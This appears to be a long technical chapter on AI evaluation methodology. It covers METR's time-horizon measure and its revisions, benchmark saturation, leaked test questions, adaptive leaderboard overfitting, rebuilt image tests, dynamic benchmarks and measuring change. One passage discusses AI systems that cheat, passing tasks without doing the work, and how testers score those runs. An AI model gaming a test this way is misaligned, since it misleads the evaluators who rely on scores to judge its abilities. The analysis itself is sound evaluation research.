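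Suppose two engineers complete a task in 20 and 45 minutes and a third fails. The task's length is the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(20 × 45) = 30 minutes. An AI system makes eight runs on each of ten tasks of this length and passes 64 of the 80 runs, or 80%. On ten tasks of 8 hours it passes 16 of 80, or 20%. The log-odds of success fall by 2.77, from ln 4 to −ln 4, and ln t rises by the same amount, ln 16, so β is 1. The system's 50% horizon is two hours, because the curve crosses 50% halfway between the two lengths on the logarithmic scale, at √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes.

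The horizon for any other success rate p follows by solving the equation for t:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For p = 0.8 this gives 120 × ¼ = 30 minutes, and for p = 0.95 a little over 6 minutes. With β = 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 7.5 minutes. A real fit uses all the tasks at once and gives less weight to each task in a large family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated ones.

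METR ignores how long the system itself takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can work for two hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliability at all. He has a point, but a 50% success rate need not mean a 50% chance of success on every task. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, all passes or all failures, where independent runs would have produced about 60%. To a considerable extent, then, a system completes some tasks of a given length every time and fails others every time. A user who knows which tasks it completes every time can rely on it for those.

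The logistic curve is a convenience, and METR's remark about long chains of actions suggests a different one. If a system makes a fatal mistake at a constant rate λ per minute of human working time, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and its 80% horizon is always about a third of its 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both curves to results on a public collection of mathematical programming problems. They ranked the systems almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. On METR's tasks the constant rate looks wrong, at least for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes is only a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours. Some of its failures evidently have little to do with length.

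To measure progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date. If the horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ in d days, the doubling time is

$$D = \frac{d}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

In the first version of the plot, the length of task that systems could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR did not use release dates to fit the success curves, so the method did not build in this steady growth.

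### What a new set of tasks did to old results

In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite of 170 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a system could pass without doing the work. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. It then retested some of the old systems.

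| System | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from the first days of January, introduces the measure with the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. By the end of the month the figure was 5 hours 20 minutes, although nobody had retrained the model.

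The trend became steeper because the estimates for older systems fell and those for newer systems rose. The doubling time dropped from 165 to 131 days for systems since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for systems since 2024. The second change raises the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. The old and new trends are based on partly different systems, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33. Some of the others had been withdrawn by the company.

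METR measured the effect of the harness separately, as the decomposition in the first section requires. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in Vivaria to 6.0 in Inspect and o3's fell from 94 to 78, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, the two harnesses gave almost the same horizons for the three systems METR ran in both. Most of the revision therefore came from the change in tasks and from chance.

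Chance could explain much of this. GPT-5's new value lies well inside its old confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes, but the later GPT-4's new value falls below its old interval, which began at 4.0 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. That is awkward for a unit meant to be independent of any one test, because if human time captured all of a task's difficulty for AI, swapping in other tasks of known length would add noise to the trend but not bias it.

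*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the revision as confirmation that progress had sped up in 2024. The revision is weaker evidence than that, because it mainly changed the measuring instrument, and the two suites share too many tasks for the second to be an independent check on the first. METR considers the new suite better and may well be right, in which case the steeper trend is the better estimate. But combining the GPT-4 results from the old suite with the GPT-5 result from the new one would have produced a growth rate that neither suite gives on its own.

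### Precision near the top of the suite

The new suite more than doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or longer, from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 89 days, that range spans about eleven months of progress.

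The interval is so lopsided because METR computes it by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs, with replacement, and fitting the curve again each time. Some samples leave out most of the long tasks that the system fails, which makes the estimated horizon much longer. The interval for a system that passed every task would have no upper limit. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the data provide almost no evidence about the curve beyond that length.

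When long tasks no longer constrain the curve, other factors begin to affect it. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting program, which had included a penalty on large values of the slope β. Statisticians often add such penalties to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but this one made every curve a little too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon for strong systems. Suppose a system passes 80% of 4-hour tasks. The curve reaches 50% at 16 hours if β = 1 and at 18.7 hours if β = 0.9, so a 10% error in the slope produces a 17% error in the horizon. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier ones.

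Very easy tasks cause a stranger distortion. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. The logistic curve allows for hardly any such failures unless it is shallow, and a shallow curve reaches 50% later. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all of these short tasks, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A strictly better record produced a lower score. (The 80% horizon moved in the sensible direction and almost doubled, to over two hours.)

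A handful of tasks can affect a horizon estimate just as much. Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other systems' horizons change by 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better on these than its predecessor, and on one of them the success rate went from 0 to 100%. METR's preferred explanation, rather than a leak, is that the system is good at this kind of optimisation problem and that small numbers of tasks carry too much weight. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers.

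METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the estimates from reasonable choices differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. A curve with the same slope for every system gave the best predictions for task families left out of the fitting, which suggests that there is too little data to estimate a separate slope reliably for each system.

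Marcus proposes getting around saturation by requiring a higher success rate. He argues that even if a system passes nearly everything at the 50% level, it has plenty of room to improve on the same tasks at 80 or 95%. This is true, and the 80% crossing has the advantage of lying among tasks that METR actually has. But as the comparison of curves shows, the 80% figure is no more precise than the 50% one. Precision is worse at 95%, because the result depends on rare failures at short tasks, some of which may reflect faults in the task.

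Testers also have to decide how to score runs in which a system cheats, passing a task without doing the work it called for. Counting these runs as failures lowers the horizon, counting them as successes raises it, and leaving them out gives a value in between. When so few long tasks constrain the curve, a handful of these runs can change the result considerably.

Each of the three ways to treat a cheating run can bias the estimate. Counting the run as a failure understates the system's ability if it could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the system with work it didn't do. Dropping it assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether the system could have succeeded. But a system may well cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, and dropping those runs would remove the evidence that limits the horizon estimate.

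### The human sample

When task length is measured by how long people take, the result depends on which people are timed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that it is less open about this than about the artificiality of its tasks. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

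The sample of long tasks is small, and only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer have measured human times. The rest have estimates. METR's March analysis measured the resulting noise by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with the times of successful human attempts. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of 4.

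Noise this large probably makes horizons near the top of the suite too high, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length someone overestimated. METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the lengths, observing how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. On average, this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little trust in the exact figure and cannot rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, which treats every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

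Bias affects METR's estimates differently from noise. A constant bias in the sample changes the estimated horizons but not their growth rate. If all the testers were twice as fast as typical engineers, every recorded task length would be half of what it should be, and so would every horizon. But ln h and ln t would shift by the same amount, so the fitted success rates and the doubling time would not change.

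*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. It carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

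A bias that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger engineers on the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to test this. If the testers on 4-minute tasks were typical but those on 8-hour tasks were twice as fast as typical engineers, the recorded range from 4 minutes to 8 hours would contain 6.9 doublings, but the same tasks would span 7.9 doublings in a typical engineer's time. The true doubling time would then be 13% shorter than the measured one, and METR would have understated the speed of progress. METR could also have overstated it, if outsiders lose more time on long tasks because they don't know the code.

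Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of the METR paper's authors has defended its central findings against criticism of the method. METR's own analysis concedes a fair amount on the hours. It calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty and regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, larger than any choice of statistical model. On the evidence so far, Witkin's complaint about the sample does serious damage to a statement such as "this system can do 12-hour tasks" and much less to the statement that horizons have been doubling every few months. (His complaint about unrealistic tasks concerns what happens outside the test, and better timing of more people would not answer it.)

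### Between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's public data, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of time with a flexible function f of it, which can only rise and has the same shape for all systems:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

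Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system j, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If f is a straight line, this is METR's curve with a common slope. Estimated from the data, f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI system.

This changes the meaning of ratios between horizons. The 50% horizon h is the length at which f(log₂ h) = α/β, so its growth with ability is

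$$\frac{d\log_2 h}{d\alpha} = \frac{1}{\beta f'(\log_2 h)}$$

Where the slope f′ is small, the horizon grows quickly as ability increases. If the slope falls to a third of its usual value, a gain in ability that would usually double the horizon multiplies it by eight. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's plot. So the equal-interval problem remains when ability is measured in hours, and taking logarithms doesn't remove it.

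A second version of the model goes further and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty:

$$b_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $b_i$ is the difficulty of task i for AI, $T_i$ its human time, ξ an effect shared by its family F(i), and ε whatever is peculiar to the task. It also allows for the unanimity of repeated runs. Eight identical outcomes on one task tell the tester less than eight outcomes on different tasks, and METR's original likelihood treats the two alike.

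Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth, in rotation. Both models beat the common-slope version of METR's curve on all twelve accuracy measures. The improvement came largely from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual systems the difference is within the margin of error, and for the strongest ones the curves nearly coincide. The reanalysis therefore changes an earlier part of the graph more than the recent part, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

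They also found that the abilities α, plotted on a suitably stretched scale without being converted to time, happened to match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore represent ability in the Rasch sense well, even though its labels in minutes and hours are somewhat inaccurate. This inaccuracy matters little for judging whether progress is steady, but the times were the reason for preferring this measure to an abstract index.

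The flat stretch could come from the way AI systems work or from the tasks METR wrote at those lengths, and METR's data alone aren't enough to tell which. Results in other fields make it risky to use human time as a general measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to use it for questions about videos, where it predicted success poorly, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

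### The suite of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. Growth remains exponential for some capabilities, mainly those where a program can check the answer.

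Because the tasks differ, a growth rate from the new suite is not comparable with the 89 days from the January suite without the kind of side-by-side analysis METR did for the earlier change. Besides the horizons, the update contains diagnostics of the time-horizon method, robustness checks and another statistical model, which METR calls MCI.

Longer tasks restore some of the lost precision, since leading systems fail more of them. They also make the results depend more on estimated human times, because few organisations can pay several engineers to spend weeks on the same task just to time them. Estimates for such tasks are unlikely to be more accurate than the ones METR checked in March, a fifth of which were off by more than a factor of 4.

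Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that the nearly linear relation between human time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again somewhere beyond 30 hours, horizons will jump in that range with little gain in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons will seem to stall even though systems are improving as fast as before. A tester who fits METR's original curve will not notice either case, because that curve assumes a linear relation. To detect them, the tester has to estimate each new task's difficulty from AI systems' answers and compare it with the human time, which brings back part of the method that measuring in hours was meant to replace.

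## Replacing test questions as they become too easy or too well known

Linking and human timing let a tester compare results from different sets of questions, but they don't keep the questions useful. A question stops being useful once the leading systems all pass it or have learned the answer. Both happen to any fixed test that people care about, often long before anyone notices. A benchmark's owner should therefore plan from the start to keep replacing questions, much as an examination board writes a new paper every year.

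### How quickly tests fill up

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, most of which appear in the reports of major AI developers. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest level anyone has observed. If the top models are inseparable at a lower level, they call the benchmark stagnated. Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n items:

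$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

An index near 1 means the gap between the top models is small compared with the noise. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

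The formula uses √n where an ordinary standard error would use n. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. With n instead, the standard error on Math-500 falls to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which counts as low saturation in the study. Across the whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of the study's five bands after this change, although their order stays much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92). The "nearly half" figure is therefore sensitive to this choice. The finding that larger tests are less saturated also follows partly from the formula, because n appears in it.

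The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling. LiveBench, whose owners update it regularly, has an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are only about 79%, so it has stagnated by the study's definition.

Saturation was only somewhat more common among older benchmarks. It affected 42.9% of those under two years old and 54.5% of those over five, and the trend was not statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, therefore treats the trend as only suggestive.

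The study found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, though the comparison is rough because crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older. Keeping test data hidden was not associated with a longer useful life. One of the study's examples of a durable test, the puzzle collection ARC-AGI, has since lost much of its value for comparing the strongest models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version.

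The evidence about hidden data is much weaker, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the chance of saturation, from 48% to 24%, two or more of four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and private and public tests would look alike. The result is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but four private tests are too few to show that secrecy has no benefit.

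### Leaked questions

Contamination is the most familiar reason for replacing questions. In the simplest case, a share c of the items has leaked, a system passes all of those, and it passes the rest at its honest rate p:

$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)\,p$$

If a fifth of the questions leak and systems answer all of those correctly, a system that would otherwise score 50% scores 60%, and one that would otherwise score 90% scores 92%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32. The test therefore looks more saturated than it is, and someone who sees only the scores may conclude that the task has become easy.

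Akhtar and colleagues cite two earlier findings on how often test questions leak. Balloccu and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Deng and colleagues deleted parts of test questions and found that GPT-4 and Claude could fill the gaps with suspicious accuracy. This method detects verbatim memorization, but it can miss a model that trained on paraphrased or translated questions.

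Comparing old questions with fresh ones can also catch those cases if the tester has a model that could not have seen either set. Suppose such a model scores 60% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, so the new ones are harder by 0.41 in log-odds. A later model scores 80% on the old questions and 62% on the new ones. Its score on the new questions predicts about 71% on the old ones, so about nine points of its 80% appear to come from a leak. The calculation again assumes measurement invariance, here meaning that the new questions are harder by the same amount for both models.

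### Wear without leaks

A test can wear out even if nobody ever sees a question. Suppose a developer submits k versions of a system to a secret test of n items and learns only the total scores. If the developer chose all the versions before seeing any score, standard probability theory limits the damage:

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For a 5% risk, this gives ε = √(ln(40k)/2n). With 10,000 items (n) and 100 versions (k), ε is about 0.02, or two percentage points. The error grows like √(log k/n), so extra submissions add very little error.

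This guarantee fails when the developer uses earlier scores to choose the next version. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions whose answers are hidden. The attacker submits many lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among them. The vote combines the lists' slight advantages over chance, so the final list scores well above 50% on this test but no better than chance on any other.

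The error from this attack grows like √(k/n). For 10,000 items and 100 submissions that is 0.10, against 0.02 for submissions chosen in advance, leaving out constant factors. Those factors matter at this scale, because a normal approximation puts the vote among 100 random lists at only about 52%, which is within the two points that a tester should allow for anyway. With 2,500 submissions the vote reaches about 61%, while the allowance for submissions chosen in advance rises only to 2.4 points. This attack is therefore little threat to a test owner who accepts a hundred submissions from one developer, but it is a threat to one who accepts thousands.

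*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of this problem and showed that a tester can, in principle, answer a number of adaptive queries exponential in the sample size n. The same group introduced a practical method, the reusable holdout, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The developer has a training set, and the tester keeps a separate holdout set. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares each proposed system's accuracy on the two sets. If the figures are close, the developer gets back only the training accuracy and so learns little about the holdout. If they are far apart, the developer gets the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget for such answers.

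Dwork and colleagues tried this on data with 10,000 random attributes and unrelated labels. They selected attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training set and the holdout, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on an ordinary holdout was over 63%, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new data. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting.

The method is hard to apply to language models because it needs a training set drawn from the same population as the test, which general tests of reasoning or coding rarely have. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm needs only the test. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. With a margin of one percentage point, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many versions the developer submits,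 so the developer learns little from most attempts.

The Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For 10,000 items and 100 submissions this is 0.11, no better than the 0.10 for ordinary scoring, again ignoring constants. At 10,000 submissions it is 0.12, while the bound for ordinary scoring, √(k/n), has reached 1 and is uninformative. The Ladder is therefore useful when there are many submissions. It also depends on knowing who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so a test needs roughly ten times as many items if a developer has ten accounts.

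Reusing a test seems to distort scores much less in practice than theory allows. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions and the public ranking used 3,600 items. The worst-case expression √(k/n) is 0.70 here, yet the public scores differed from scores on fresh items by no more than chance would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who only ask whether a new version clearly beats their old one behave much as they would under the Ladder. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) draw a similar lesson for validity in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, that adaptive reuse can greatly widen the margin of error but doesn't always invalidate the conclusion.

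### Rebuilding two image tests

The best evidence on reusing a test for years comes from image classification. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had been tuning their models on for almost ten years. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original selection and labelling procedure as closely as they could. Then they ran old and new models on both the original and new test sets.

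| Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.62 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the newest models lost the fewest percentage points, and the ranking hardly changed. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Each point gained on the original test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to the new images being a little harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the scores almost exactly matched those on the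 original ImageNet test.

The log-odds column, calculated here from their scores, somewhat weakens the argument about newer models. A percentage near 100 has little room to fall, and in log-odds the best models lost slightly more than the weak ones. Some overfitting may therefore have occurred, but it can't have been large, since the models that led the old test also led the new one.

The size of the drop is the more worrying result for anyone who wants to renew a test. Recht and colleagues tried hard to reproduce ImageNet, yet models scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on their new version, a loss they equated to about five years of progress. An organisation that had switched to the new test without rerunning the old models would have reported a sharp fall in ability.

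We need more evidence to extend the study's reassuring finding to language models, because their training data may include the test questions. The image classifiers in the study learned from fixed training sets that didn't include the test images.

### Four ways to renew a test

Testers have tried several ways of getting new questions, and each leaves a different weakness.

| New questions | Main protection | Remaining weakness | Cost to comparability |
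|---|---|---|---|
| Written after the model's training data ends | Leaks | May be as easy as the old ones | Earlier models must retake every new set |
| Generated by a program | Memorised answers | The model can learn the pattern | Small while the program stays the same |
| Kept private | Public leaks | Tuning to the scores, errors that outsiders can't see | Small until the owner replaces items |
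| Written to defeat current models | Saturation | Bad labels, bias against the target model | Large |

Dated questions are the most direct answer to contamination, but they don't by themselves prevent saturation. Besides LiveBench, the study of 60 benchmarks found an index of 0.77 for LiveCodeBench, another test with regularly added questions. If the strongest systems pass nearly every question of a certain kind, newer questions of that kind won't separate them. The protection against contamination is also temporary. A question from March is safe for a model whose training data ends in January but may not be for its successor, so a fair comparison of the two has to use questions newer than both models' training data.

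A program can produce any number of questions by changing the names and numbers in a template. Memorising the answer to one version doesn't help with the others, and the versions are usually close enough in difficulty for scores to stay comparable. But a model that has practised on thousands of examples may learn the template instead of the broader skill. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between 14 templated benchmarks and 46 others. Fully synthetic benchmarks were less saturated, but they were also recent, so it's too early to say the method is the reason.

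Private questions are best for keeping scores comparable over time, because the test's owner can reuse them. But a benchmark has to be public enough for people to adopt it while private enough to prevent gaming, according to a textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab. To test a commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers, the test's owner also has to send the questions there and rely on the company not to keep them for training.

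Akhtar and colleagues' recommendations include rotating hidden subsets, which is a sensible compromise. If the owner replaces the oldest quarter of the items every three months, consecutive versions share three quarters of their items, which can serve as anchors. After a year none of the original items are left, so comparing results over that period requires linking each version to the next or rerunning the old models.

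### Questions written against the current models

Dynabench, a platform introduced in 2021, has people look for examples that a current model gets wrong. This helps prevent saturation because the questions get harder as models improve, but it also makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose models A and B each pass 80% of a large pool of questions and their failures are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the questions that A failed, A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 80%, though they are equally able. Choosing questions that several different models fail would reduce this bias, but a model that resembled none of them would still have an advantage.

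In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether dynamic benchmarking keeps producing better models. In their basic setting, developers fit a model to the current data, annotators find its errors, and the organiser adds those errors to the data for the next round. If each model learned its data perfectly, no later model would repeat an earlier error. At most one of the first three models would then get any given question wrong, so a majority vote among them would always be right.

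Real models have some error rate, ε, even on the data they learn from. Shirali and colleagues prove that the vote after three rounds has an error of order ε², provided the starting data resemble the questions of interest. If ε is 10%, the vote's error is roughly 1%. Progress can then stall because each earlier set of errors gets less weight as the mixture of data grows, so a new model may again fail questions that earlier models had learned to answer. A two-level design, which runs several of these processes and combines their results in another such process, reaches an error of order ε³, or roughly 0.1% in the same example. It needs far more organisation, and deeper designs may be impractical.

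These results concern the models that a dynamic benchmark helps to build, but wrong labels are a more serious problem for measurement. Shirali and colleagues show that when some labels are wrong, a dynamic benchmark concentrates on the mislabelled examples and no longer represents the original questions. An annotator who looks for a model's apparent errors will also find cases where the model was right and the answer key was wrong.

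### Faulty questions near the top

The same thing happens on an ordinary test when scores get high. Suppose a share f of the items is so faulty that no correct answer passes, and a system passes the sound items at rate p. The share of its failures that the faults account for is

$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

If 5% of a test's items are faulty, they cause about 10% of the failures of a system that passes half the sound items. That share rises to 34% for a system that passes 90% of the sound items, and to 84% for one that passes 99%. A test owner may therefore tolerate a few faulty items for years and then find that they cause nearly all of the leading systems' failures.

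SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems, went through something like this. A system has to fix a fault in an open-source program, and automatic tests check the fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The technology site The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. (OpenAI chose problems with many failures, so the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower.)

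If those tests rejected every correct solution except the original programmer's, a system that didn't remember the original solutions could score at most about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes, so a score above 84% might even be evidence of contamination. Real tests aren't quite so strict, and a model can sometimes find the expected solution by itself, but the example shows why removing leaked items and repairing faulty ones should be done together.

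Statistical checks can find some of the faults before a benchmark reaches this stage. A typical warning sign is an item that weak systems pass more often than strong ones. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, up to 84% of the items flagged by such checks had real errors, such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or faults in the grading. However, the checks only work when the systems' results vary. If every system fails an item, only an expert can tell whether it is very hard or impossible.

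Experts also make mistakes when they write test questions. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems written by mathematicians. Epoch AI's corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), came with an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on that tier was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026.

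The two percentages come from different tests, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original tier had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 9% of the sound problems. The corrections matter far more for the highest scores, where one problem is worth 2.3 points. Testers can put earlier models on the corrected scale by regrading their stored answers where only the answer key was wrong, but they have to rerun the models on any problem whose wording changed.

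## Estimating an ability that moves during and between tests

Even a test with fresh, flawless questions measures a system only as it was when it was tested. Most benchmarks report the result as a single number, which is good enough if the system stays the same until someone relies on that number. But a developer may retrain the system a week later, and an agent that takes notes may improve halfway through the test. A tester can instead use all the answers together to estimate a path θ(t), the ability at every time t. The path can show whether a change was sudden or gradual, and how uncertain the estimate is between tests. To estimate it, the tester has to assume something about how ability changes over time.

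### Subtracting one score from another

Psychometricians have long distrusted the simplest way to measure change, which is to test twice and subtract the first score from the second. *The Measurement of Growth* (Lord, 1956) gives an example in which this subtraction produced badly misleading gains.

Suppose a tester gives many systems equivalent tests in March and October. On each occasion the scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.9, so real differences between systems account for 0.9 of the variance and error for 0.1. The March and October scores correlate at 0.8. The variance of the real changes is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2, while the two errors together also contribute 0.2. The reliability of the difference is

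$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho_{11} + \rho_{22} - 2\rho_{12}}{2 - 2\rho_{12}} = \frac{0.9 + 0.9 - 1.6}{2 - 1.6} = 0.5$$

where ρ₁₁ and ρ₂₂ are the reliabilities on the two occasions and ρ₁₂ is the correlation between them. Two very good tests have produced a mediocre measure of change. Subtraction removes most of the stable differences between systems, which made each test reliable, but it removes none of the error. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* points out that the problem is worst when the correlation comes close to the reliabilities, which is typical of a good test repeated after a short interval.

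Lord's remedy was to estimate each real gain by regression on both scores. With the numbers above, the best estimate is the average gain plus half the difference between the system's measured gain and that average. If the average gain was 2 points and one system gained 10, its estimated real gain is 6. The method requires an average from a suitable group, and it isn't obvious which group a new leading model belongs to.

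Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, refined Lord's method and then advised against using gain scores for most purposes, "no matter how they may be adjusted or refined". They also separated independent errors from linked ones, which arise when both scores share a condition such as the scorer. Suppose a shared scorer raises the observed correlation from 0.8 to 0.85. The real changes still have a variance of 0.2, but the observed difference now has a variance of only 0.3, so its reliability is 0.67. Shared errors partly cancel, which is a good reason to keep the harness and scorer the same. (A tester who put 0.85 into the formula above would get 0.33 and draw the opposite conclusion.)

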